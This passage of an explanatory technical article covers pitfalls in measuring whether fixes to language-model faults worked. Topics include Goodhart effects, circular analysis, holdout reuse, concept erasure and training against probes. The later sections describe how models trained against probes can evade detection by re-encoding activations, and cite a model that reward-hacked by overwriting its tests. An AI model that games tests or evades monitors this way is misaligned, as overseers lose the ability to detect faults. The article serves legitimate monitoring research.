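The middle term is the tool's error specific to one repaired model. For example, a fix might make a model hedge its claims, and a probe for false claims might score hedged claims as honest. The model would also hedge on the new prompts, so the probe would repeat the mistake.

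Suppose the three terms are independent and normally distributed, with equal variances, and that a fix scores *x* above the average fix. On average each term supplies a third of the lead:

**expected true advantage = x × Var(true effect) / [Var(true effect) + Var(tool error) + Var(noise)] = x/3**

On fresh prompts the noise averages out but the other two terms remain, so the fix will score about 2*x*/3. This is still twice the true advantage, though the one-third drop in the lead looks like a full correction to the developer.

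*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the two-term version of this equation, for a reward that equals the true reward plus noise. The effect is called *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this is apparently the easiest form of the law to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. The correction is easy if the developer knows the variances. The developer can easily estimate sampling noise from the number of prompts, but separating the true effect from the tool's error requires a second measurement of the fault, such as careful human reading of each model's answers.

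Collecting more prompts from the start improves the choice, but less than one might expect. The table shows results for the best of ten fixes under the same assumptions. Each figure is an average distance above the mean fix, measured in standard deviations of the true effects.

| Prompts used to choose | Score when chosen | Same tool, fresh prompts | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (noise as large as the other terms) | 2.67 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
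| Unlimited (no noise) | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1.09 |

With unlimited prompts, the second score would match the first exactly, but half of it would still be the tool's error. Agreement between the two scores therefore shows only that the developer used enough prompts. Retraining the winning fix from a new random seed would be a slightly better check because it would resample any error specific to one training run, though error that comes from the fix itself would remain.

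The table also shows that choosing by score helps. A developer using the noisy score picks a fix 0.89 units above average, compared with 1.54 for someone who could see the true effects. It often makes sense to use a tool to choose the fix and a different method to measure how well the fix worked.

### When the best score goes to a bad fix

That reassurance depends on how the error is distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting harder on the score keeps improving the goal, even when the two are correlated. In a second example, the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not especially rare, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. In that case, selecting harder drives the goal towards its minimum. In *Scaling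 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true reward also did not always rise with the proxy, which regressional Goodhart alone can't explain.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests a rough limit on how selective to be. When the measure's error has a thick tail, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and choosing the top-scoring fix out of ten selects 10%, which falls below it.

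A fix that silences the detector without removing the fault would have much the same effect as an unlimited tail, which a score from 0% to 100% can't have. Suppose one fix in twenty does this and always scores higher than the other fixes. Such a fix wins 40% of the time among ten candidates and 92% of the time among fifty. As the developer adds candidates, the model they end up with gets worse, even though the true effect of the best of the other fixes improves.

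*Embedded Agency* discusses a less aggressive way of selecting, called a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction instead of always taking the maximum. Picking at random from the top ten of the fifty fixes would produce a silencer about 25% of the time, but the developer would give up some true effect in the ordinary case. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common silencers are. The developer can't learn that from the scores alone, because the tool scores a silencer and an excellent fix alike.

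### Double dipping

Neuroscientists met a version of this problem when they began searching brain scans for the places that respond to a stimulus. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into about 100,000 small volumes, called voxels, and a study usually analyses only a few of them closely. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues criticised "double dipping", the use of the same data both to select voxels and to measure the effect in them. They examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found double dipping in at least 57, though they did not think that all 57 had reached wrong conclusions.

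Their main demonstration used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all of the data to select voxels that differed between conditions. They then split the data, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy. They got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers, because they had already used the test half to help choose the voxels.

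When they chose the voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75% and remained significant. So one of the two original findings was real, but the circular analysis had made it look the same as the false one.

The bias remains even when the first test finds a real effect. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located it by comparing A with D, using a strict statistical test, and then compared A with B in the same data. The second comparison should have given a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so in 20 of 100 simulations, because the selection had favoured voxels where noise raised the response to A.

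Interpretability researchers face the same temptation with features instead of voxels. Suppose a developer picks the ten features, out of millions, that are most active in a faulty model's responses, and then applies a fix that does nothing. The ten features will usually be less active on new responses because their original readings were partly due to chance, so the fix will seem to have worked. To avoid this, the developer needs to take both the "before" and "after" readings on responses that weren't used to choose the features. For a similar reason, Ustaomeroglu and Qu were right to judge their penalised models on separate prompts.

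Hu and Tang tried the equivalent for instructions, scoring the starting and current versions on 64 items that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Fresh items helped less with choosing an instruction. In the one setting where they drew a new selection set each round, the final instruction was no better.

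### Reusing a set of held-out prompts

A developer who checks a fix on reserved prompts, dislikes the result, changes the fix and checks again has begun to fit the fix to those prompts, so they are no longer a fresh test. Statisticians call such a reserved set a *holdout*, and call choices that depend on earlier results *adaptive*. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains that the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions if they are all fixed in advance, but can grow in proportion to that number if each question depends on earlier answers and the answers are plain averages.

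Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed the damage on artificial data in *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, August 2015). They generated 10,000 random attributes and gave every example a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Their simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated with the label in the training set and used the holdout to confirm each correlation. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the same holdout.

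Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. Applied to fixes, the analyst would be the developer, who can read a working set of prompts freely but can't see results on the reserved prompts. For each repaired model, the program would

1. compute the tool's average score on the working prompts and on the reserved prompts;
2. return the working average if the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise;
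3. otherwise return the reserved average with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget;
4. stop answering once the budget runs out.

When the working score is close to the reserved score, the developer learns almost nothing about the reserved prompts except that the two sets agree. If the scores differ more than that, noise in the answer hides the contribution of any single prompt. This approach comes from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person in it. If changing one prompt barely changes the probability of any answer Thresholdout gives, the developer can't tailor a fix to the quirks of particular prompts. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, though its answers could be off by up to four percentage points.

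For most developers, the method is probably more useful as a warning than as a procedure. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves how large the holdout must be. For 100 answers, all within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, and a budget of ten corrections, the theorem requires about 55 million reserved prompts. By a standard bound, using new prompts every time needs about 1,700 per answer, or 170,000 in all. The theorem is very cautious, and the experiment worked with a holdout of 10,000, but the theorem improves on using new prompts only when the number of questions is enormous. Developers can often write or generate new prompts cheaply, while medical researchers can't get new patients that way. Thresholdout makes more sense where each case is expensive, such as responses labelled by experts.

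Thresholdout's guarantee also covers only the average of the function the developer submits, on data like the reserved data. If that function is a probe's score, Thresholdout protects the estimate of the probe's average score on similar prompts. In the earlier calculation, it would correct *x* to 2*x*/3 and leave the rest of the error in place. If the developer instead submitted a human judgment of each response, it would protect an estimate of the fault as people see it. The guarantee would hold even for a model trained directly against the probe, as long as the developer had no direct access to the reserved prompts, and Thresholdout would correctly report that the probe rarely fires on that model.

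## Faults the tool does not see

A tool can overstate how well a fix worked even if the developer tried only one fix, used plenty of fresh prompts and kept the tool's score out of training. This happens when the tool misses part of the fault and the fix works best on the part the tool detects.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 faulty answers on a large test set and the tool flags 800 of them, a recall of 80%. The developer studies the flagged answers and writes training examples to correct them. The fix removes 95% of the kind of fault the tool flags, but only 30% of the kind it misses.

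| Faulty answers | Before the fix | After the fix | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags | 800 | 40 | 95% |
| The tool misses | 200 | 140 | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 82% |

The tool's count falls by 95%, while the true number of faulty answers falls by 82%. The tool's recall drops from 80% to 22% (40 out of 180). A developer who assumes recall is still 80% might divide 40 by 0.8 and estimate that 50 faulty answers remain, when there are 180. If a second round of the fix had the same effects, it would leave 2 faults that the tool flags and 98 that it misses, a recall of 2%.

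The tool would still flag every answer it flagged before, but the fix has removed most of those answers. Recall falls even though the model hasn't learned to evade the tool, because recall depends on the mix of faults as well as on the tool. In the earlier example, recall stayed at 90% because the fix removed 90% of both detected and undetected faults. A fix designed from the tool's output is unlikely to remove both at the same rate.

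The developer therefore has to measure recall again after the fix, using labels from another source, because the tool's flags don't show which faults it missed. People could read a random sample of the unflagged answers. In a test set of 10,000 answers, about 1.4% of the unflagged ones would still be faulty, so reading 1,000 of them would turn up about 14 faults. That is enough to estimate the tool's recall at between 15% and 40%. A second automated judge would take less human work, but it helps only if it catches faults that the tool misses. Recall also has to be measured again for the hallucination probe that Goodfire used as a reward.

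### Debiasing along a gender direction

Researchers encountered this problem in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. Simple subtraction in this embedding solves analogies such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan", but it also produces the analogy in the paper's title.

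To measure the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one word in each pair from the other, and extracted the single direction that accounted for most of the variation in the differences. They called this the gender direction, *g*. One of their scores for an embedding was

**direct bias = average over gender-neutral words of |cos(word, g)|**

which is zero if no neutral word points even slightly towards either gender. For 327 occupations the score was 0.08. The approach had some outside support, since an occupation's position along the she–he difference correlated at 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped it was.

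Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same direction, *g*, for the fix. They removed each neutral word's component along *g*, then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally far from both. Any embedding would have zero direct bias after this treatment, whatever other bias it still contained, so a pass has a strength of 1 and is no evidence that the fix worked.

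Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias could also be indirect. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. But they also calculated that share from *g*, so it becomes zero once both words have lost their component along *g*. They had crowd workers judge the debiased embedding, which was a more independent test but narrower than a search for gender anywhere in the embedding.

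Gonen and Goldberg (2019) made that search in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and used a clustering algorithm to sort the debiased versions into two groups, without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the gender bias of 88.9% of them, compared with 98.3% before debiasing.

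Removing one direction out of 300 barely changes the distances between most words. After the removal, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. A rival method trained a new embedding to concentrate gender in one number that users could then drop. It did worse when tested with a classifier, which still recovered gender for 96.5% of words.

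Gonen and Goldberg labeled words by their position along the gender direction in the original embedding, so the labels were not fully independent of the tool. The experiment could show that bias the direction had once detected was still present, but it couldn't reveal bias the direction had never detected. It also measured whether gender was recoverable, not whether the remaining bias caused harm. Gonen and Goldberg argued that a CV-screening program could pick up the remaining patterns, but they didn't test one.

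### What linear erasure guarantees

If removing one direction is not enough, a developer can remove more. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict gender from word embeddings, deleted the direction it used, and repeated the process on what was left. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Deleting ten directions learned by the classifiers lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions taken from pairs such as "she" and "he" left it at 80.7%.

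The result also passed two of the tests from *Lipstick on a Pig*. Clusters no longer matched gender, and the same kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance at predicting it. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, so a developer who had repeated only those two tests would have wrongly concluded that gender was gone. Another test from *Lipstick on a Pig* counts how many of a profession's nearest neighbours were originally biased towards one gender. The correlation between that count and the profession's original bias fell from 0.852 before the deletions to 0.734 after them, so much of the bias among neighbouring words remained.

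Deleting what a probe uses can also remove more than the target concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) made conditions as favourable as possible for learning only that concept, and the probe still put weight on other features.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, turned repeated deletion into a single step with a proof. They showed that linear classifiers can't recover a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activations. For a linear classifier and any of the usual (convex) losses, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's mean. If the means coincide, the classifier in effect has to give every class the same prediction, so it can't beat a constant guess. LEACE makes the means equal with

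**r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − mean of x)**

Here *W* rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, *P* picks out the directions that vary with the concept, and *W⁺* undoes the rescaling. The edit removes one direction for a yes-or-no concept, and it changes the activations the least among edits of this linear form. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase part-of-speech information from a layer of the language model BERT. The iterative method removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left some of the information readable.

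The guarantee covers linear classifiers at the layer where the developer applies the edit, on the data used to fit the edit. Belrose and colleagues could extend it to other layers by erasing the concept at each layer in turn, refitting every time because each edit changes the activations in later layers. But they conjectured that, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated, any edit that hides the concept from every nonlinear classifier will also damage other information.

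Even a linear classifier can still treat groups differently after erasure. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used the erased representations to predict each person's profession. For people in a given profession, they measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified that profession correctly. Erasure cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

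A proof by He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* helps explain this. Suppose the attribute to erase is associated with the outcome of a yes-or-no task, and group the examples by that outcome. The overall covariance between activations and the attribute then combines the covariance within each group and a part due to the association. LEACE sets the total to zero. If the representation still carries a linear signal for the task, the part due to the association isn't zero, so the covariance within the groups has to cancel it. The attribute therefore stays linearly readable within at least one group.

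He and colleagues measured how much attribute information remains in four image models after LEACE, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the mathematics requires. On new images, a fresh linear probe scored 0.538–0.554 and a small neural network scored 0.863–0.903. The first probe would have scored 0.5 even if the neural network had scored 1.

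Other reasonable checks can fail too. He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from X-ray representations meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tubes with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. A test on all patients together can miss this, because its AUC of 0.804 is below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives. He and colleagues recommend testing nonlinear classifiers within each task group. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also supplements the usual linear test with a nonlinear probe and separate linear probes for each task class.

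Recent methods try to erase nonlinear information too. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, match the whole distribution of each class instead of only its mean. They found that the concept became harder to recover as they kept fewer dimensions, so the protection may also remove other information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a network to rebuild the original activations from an erased version plus the concept's label. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased version is statistically independent of the concept, the erased version keeps all other information and no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from it.

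On biographies encoded with BERT, Simai and colleagues reduced gender prediction to about chance while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%, compared with 61% for the best earlier method. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee either of the proof's conditions, and the proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. To check whether erasure worked on a real model, the developer still has to train new classifiers and see whether they fail, and a stronger classifier may still recover the concept even if they do.

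### A correct diagnosis may not show where to intervene

Even a tool that describes a model correctly can be a poor guide to where a developer should change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by *causal tracing*. The method adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", until the model can no longer give the right answer. It then restores the original activations at one place and measures the recovery:

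**tracing effect = P(right answer | noise, activations restored) − P(right answer | noise)**

In causal tracing, a large effect from restoring activations suggests that they carry the fact. The editing method ROME used average tracing results to choose which layer's weights to change. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing could also guide that choice for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly and used ROME at each of nine layers to insert a false answer, such as placing a Madrid university in Sweden. They then compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer.

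Edits generally did not work better where the tracing effect was larger, as they should have if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

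This test is less severe than it sounds because ROME worked at almost every tested layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The link was clearest when they edited the model to answer correctly on the same noised prompts that tracing uses, a task with little practical value.

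They suggest this happens because a model accumulates information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override a fact stored at another. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a more specific mechanism. An edit along a single direction can activate a normally dormant pathway, whether or not the edited weights contain the fact. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, because an edit in the wrong place could also have succeeded.

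Later work has also questioned how precisely tracing locates facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that scoring one localisation method against locations chosen by another shows only whether the two agree. It instead fixes where a model will store information before the model is trained.

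*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for continuing to locate faults before editing. It hypothesises that robust edits should target the layers that look up a fact, because an edit to the later layers that extract the answer could leave the knowledge available by another route. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, which concerned whether an edit changed the model's answers. The location of an edit could have little effect on whether the answers change and still affect whether someone can recover the old fact.

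A probe's accuracy can also be a poor guide to where steering will work. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that probes in three language models read concepts almost equally well from three-eighths of the way through the network onwards, so their accuracy gives little basis for choosing a layer. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), steering an emotion at the layer where a probe read it best had no more effect than adding a random direction, while steering across several middle-to-late layers was about 26 times stronger. Part of that difference may come from steering more layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering a single layer faded within a few layers, but the effect of steering a range of layers reached the output.

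Probe accuracy does sometimes correlate with the benefit of steering. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared the two at each layer of two speech models. The correlation was 0.004 for speakers' gender in one model and 0.643 for their age in the other. A developer can't know in advance how strong the correlation will be, so it is safer to try steering at several layers and compare the model's behaviour. It is also safer to test the best layer again on new prompts, because choosing the highest of several scores inflates it.

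## How training against the tool changes the model

A tool that misses part of a fault can mislead a developer even if its score isn't used in training. If the score is used in training, training changes the model in whatever ways lower the score, and some of those changes leave the fault in place. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, in which a monitor that becomes a training target may stop being reliable.

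A probe works because certain activations correlate with the fault in the original model. A developer who uses the probe to pick the best of ten fixes can be misled only by probe errors that happen to occur among those ten. Training against the probe can produce new errors over thousands of steps, so P(pass | not fixed) can rise well above its value for models trained without the probe. The size of the rise depends partly on whether the probe's score is used in the loss or the reward.

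### A penalty in the loss

The most direct method adds the probe's score to the loss:

**L = L_task + λ · p(h)**

Here *L_task* is the ordinary training loss, *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *p* is a probe with fixed weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A linear probe has the form *p(h) = w · h + b*, where *w* is its list of weights. The gradient of the penalty with respect to *h* is then λ*w* for every text, so each training step adjusts the model to move *h* opposite to *w*. The score falls in the same way whether the model stops making a false claim or starts representing the same claim differently.

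Suppose a faulty response has a score *s* above zero, and the later layers turn activations into behaviour through a single direction *u*. The smallest change to *h* that brings the score down to zero, and its effect on behaviour, are

**Δh = −(s / ‖w‖²) w**

**u · Δh = −s (u · w) / ‖w‖²**

If *u* and *w* are perpendicular, the score reaches zero and the behaviour doesn't change. Real layers use many directions, but the penalty still changes behaviour only to the extent that the probe reads directions the model uses. Even an accurate probe may read directions the model doesn't use. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe that separated correct from incorrect arithmetic with an AUC of 0.98, yet steering along its direction affected the model's accuracy no more than steering along a random one.

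Even if the directions match at first, training can change the later layers too. For example, it could multiply all the weights that write to a layer by an invertible matrix *A*, and all the weights that read from the layer by the inverse of *A*. If we ignore the normalisation steps in real models, the model's text stays exactly the same, but the concepts in that layer move to new directions. This doesn't change *L_task*. Removing the fault may raise *L_task*, for instance if the fault is cheating on coding tests and the task rewards passing them. In that case, training can reduce the total loss without raising *L_task* by changing the encoding instead of removing the fault.

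Researchers usually use the term *obfuscation* for a change that lowers a detector's score without removing the fault. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) prefer "circumvention" in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, because "obfuscation" suggests that the model intends to conceal something. Such a change requires no intent, since gradient descent follows any path that keeps lowering the loss.

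### The same penalty in two dimensions

If a layer had only two activations, each response would be a point on a plane. In this example, the probe reads the horizontal coordinate and flags any response where it is above 2. The table gives the centre of each group of responses before training and after four possible changes.

| Change | Faulty responses | Sound responses | Original probe | What still separates them |
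|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | Flags the faulty ones | The original probe |
| Everything shifts left | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | Flags nothing, but ranks faulty ones higher | A lower threshold |
| The difference becomes vertical | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | Flags nothing and can't rank them | A new linear probe |
| The difference becomes nonlinear | Half at (1, 3), half at (1, −1) | (1, 1) | Flags nothing and can't rank them | A nonlinear probe |
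| The difference disappears | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Flags nothing and can't rank them | Nothing at this layer |

If a probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers all fall by the same amount, and far enough, recall at the old threshold drops to zero but AUC stays the same. A developer who tracks only AUC would not notice that the probe had stopped flagging harmful answers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this kind of shift in models trained against a frozen harmfulness probe. Activations for harmful and harmless answers moved together until the harmful ones had crossed the probe's boundary. The training penalty stopped applying once an activation was a set distance past the boundary, and it put no other limit on where the activations ended up. It fell to zero while the models continued to comply with harmful requests.

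Fel and colleagues identify three further mechanisms, which match the last three rows. A concept can move to another direction, persist only in higher-order statistics such as the variance, or vanish from the layer. In the second, nonlinear case, the two groups have the same mean, which is the condition under which LEACE guarantees that linear classifiers fail. A concept that vanishes from one layer may still be in another, so the last row isn't proof of a fix either.

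Developers can also penalise the model's use of a concept instead of its presence. Fel and colleagues measure how much an output changes when the concept varies, and add the square of that change to the loss. A model that screens CVs could then represent an applicant's gender without penalty, as long as gender didn't affect its decision. This penalty doesn't directly reward hiding the concept from a probe, though training may still change how the model encodes it. When Fel and colleagues used such a penalty against sycophancy, refitting a linear probe was enough to restore monitoring.

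### Why a reward exerts less pressure

In reinforcement learning, the score reaches the weights by a less direct route. Let *π(y)* be the probability that the model writes text *y*, and *R(y)* the reward for that text. The expected reward is the sum of *π(y)R(y)* over all texts. Lambert derives its gradient using the identity ∇π = π∇log π:

**∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = average of R(y) ∇log π(y) over sampled texts**

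The reward *R(y)* only multiplies the gradient ∇log π(y). The gradient gives the direction of change that makes a text more likely, and the reward sets the size and sign of the update. If a developer subtracts a probe's score from the reward, the score becomes part of the multiplier, and the update contains no information about how to change *h* to lower the score.

This derivation assumes that the reward for a text doesn't depend on the weights. If the probe reads the model being trained, it does, and the full gradient of the average score has a second term. In simplified form, Fel and colleagues' version is

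**∇(average score) = average of [p ∇log π(y)] + average of [∇p]**

The term with ∇log π(y) changes which texts the model writes, and the term with ∇p changes the score of a text it has already written. Standard methods *detach* the score, which means they treat it as a constant and drop the ∇p term.

In the matrix example, multiplying weights by *A* and its inverse leaves the probability of every text unchanged, so ∇log π(y) is zero along that change. The policy gradient therefore doesn't push the weights towards this change, however much it would lower the probe's score, whereas a penalty in the loss does. Many current methods also compare several responses to the same prompt and reinforce the better ones. If a new encoding lowered the probe's score equally for all of them, no response would gain an advantage from it.

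The remaining pressure acts on the text the model writes. A faulty response that the probe misses keeps its full reward, so training makes it more likely, but only once the model has produced it. For a model that chooses from a fixed list of responses, the push on each one is its probability, *π(y)*, times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A very rare response therefore gets almost no push at first. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* gives an example where most of the cheating that emerged was lazy and obvious. The model almost never produced subtler cheats during training, so reinforcement learning had no chance to strengthen them.

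### What a frozen copy adds

Detaching the score stops the gradient from passing through the probe, but the activations still change as the weights change, so the same text can receive a different reward later in training. Running the probe on a *frozen copy*, an unchanged copy of the original model, prevents this. The copy processes the text that the model in training writes, and the probe scores the copy's activations.

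| Where the score comes from | Does training push directly on the encoding? | Can the score of a fixed text change? |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, score in the loss | Yes | Yes |
| Current model, detached score in the reward | No | Yes, as a side effect |
| Frozen copy, score in the reward | No | No |

When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, its score depends only on the text, so the model being trained can't earn reward by changing how it encodes information internally. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy for this reason in *Features as Rewards*, where they trained a model to correct its hallucinations. The model could still have learned to write strange text that the probe scored highly, so they also rewarded legible, on-topic text.

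A frozen copy of the model is different from a frozen probe, whose weights stay fixed but which may be reading a model that changes. The copy protects only the reward. The probe may still be unable to read the trained model afterwards, and the copy may misread texts that the original model would rarely have written.

### Objections to relying on the reward

In September 2026 a critic of detached probes argued that moving a score from the loss to the reward only replaces a fast optimiser with a slow one. Reinforcement learning exists to optimise quantities that have no usable gradient. If some texts contain the fault but score well, sampling will eventually find them. A slow optimiser also takes longer to remove the fault, which gives the model more time to find texts that the probe misses.

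The critic supposed that only one response in 10,000 is a lie that the probe misses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems for 400 steps with 256 responses per step, or 102,400 responses. A lie that rare would turn up about ten times in such a run, and each appearance would make the next one more likely. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning often runs for thousands or millions of batches, so a short experiment may be weak evidence about a long run.

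This objection is convincing about text, but it doesn't refute the argument about encoding, because the policy gradient still has no term that rewards a new encoding of the same text. The check may still fail even if the encoding stays the same. Text that hides a fault from one probe may also hide it from other probes, an automated judge and human readers, because they all depend on the same text, whereas a shift along one probe's direction may fool only that probe. Some researchers therefore guess that a reward could damage independent checks more than a penalty in the loss would.

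### Three reasons the score can fall

After training against a probe, a lower score can mean that the fault is gone, that the model has learned to write faulty text that scores well, or that it has changed its encoding. Running the original probe twice on the new texts, once on the trained model and once on a frozen copy, helps separate these outcomes:

**total change = (copy on new texts − copy on old texts) + (trained model on new texts − copy on new texts)**

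The first bracket measures the effect of the new text, and the second measures the effect of the new encoding. If the average score falls from 0.8 before training to 0.1 afterwards, and the new texts average 0.5 on the frozen copy, then the new text accounts for a drop of 0.3 and the new encoding for a drop of 0.4.

| Outcome | Frozen copy's score | Trained model's score | Independent reading of the text |
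|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is gone | Low | Low | No fault |
| The text has changed so that it scores well | Low | Low | Fault |
| The encoding has changed | High | Low | Fault |

Real cases can mix these outcomes. The probe gives the same readings whether the fault is gone or the model has learned to write faulty text that scores well, so the only way to distinguish the two is to judge the text separately.

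When Yeung and Ramaswamy trained an arithmetic model with their accurate correctness probe as the reward, the model's true accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. The model had learned to score well by picking up stylistic habits that went along with correct answers in the data used to fit the probe. After this training, steering along the probe's direction seemed to have some effect on accuracy, which it hadn't before. That test was small, but it suggests that training against a probe can also change what the probe's direction does in the model.

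Wong and colleagues used the comparison with the original model to track the changes over time. Their coding model could *reward hack*, or earn the reward without doing the task, by overwriting the tests that checked its code. When they penalised it each time a probe fired, it first learned to write hacks that the probe already missed. Its encoding changed later, after hacking had become common. Earlier work had not found that an ordinary reward penalty causes such a change. Researchers who deliberately train models to evade monitors have also found changes in the models' internal representations.

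The policy-gradient argument rules out a direct effect on the encoding, so the change Wong and colleagues observed was probably indirect. The same weights produce the texts and the activations, so an update that makes some texts more likely also changes the activations. The texts it reinforces are those whose activations scored low. The change may also have been partly a side effect of learning to hack, but that can't be the whole explanation. When another probe, fitted to hacks from the same coding task, suppressed hacking in new training runs, its scores still fell by about as much.

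### Representation drift without any pressure

*Representation drift* is a change in how a model encodes a concept during training, whether or not the training used a detector. The matrix example suggests why it can happen without a penalty. Many encodings produce the same text, so the task loss does nothing to preserve the one that a probe was trained to read.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two models and ran them unchanged after routine updates, none of which trained against the probes. Storing the weights at lower precision rarely hurt the probes, but fine-tuning lowered their AUC by at least 0.05 in more than 40% of cases. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes that detect whether a request should be refused held up well, even after training on refusals. New probes fitted to the updated models recovered most of the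 lost accuracy, so the information had usually survived in a different form.

Developers can often repair an old probe without new labels. They run the same texts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the result. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a map that could rotate, stretch and shift the activations restored the probe in all nine cases tested, while a map that could only rotate them recovered about half of what the probe had lost.

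When the activations change by Δ*h*, the score of a linear probe with weights *w* changes by *w* · Δ*h*, so movement perpendicular to *w* has no effect on the score. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that a measured change in representation doesn't by itself mean that a probe has stopped working. The developer has to test the probe on labelled responses from the new model.

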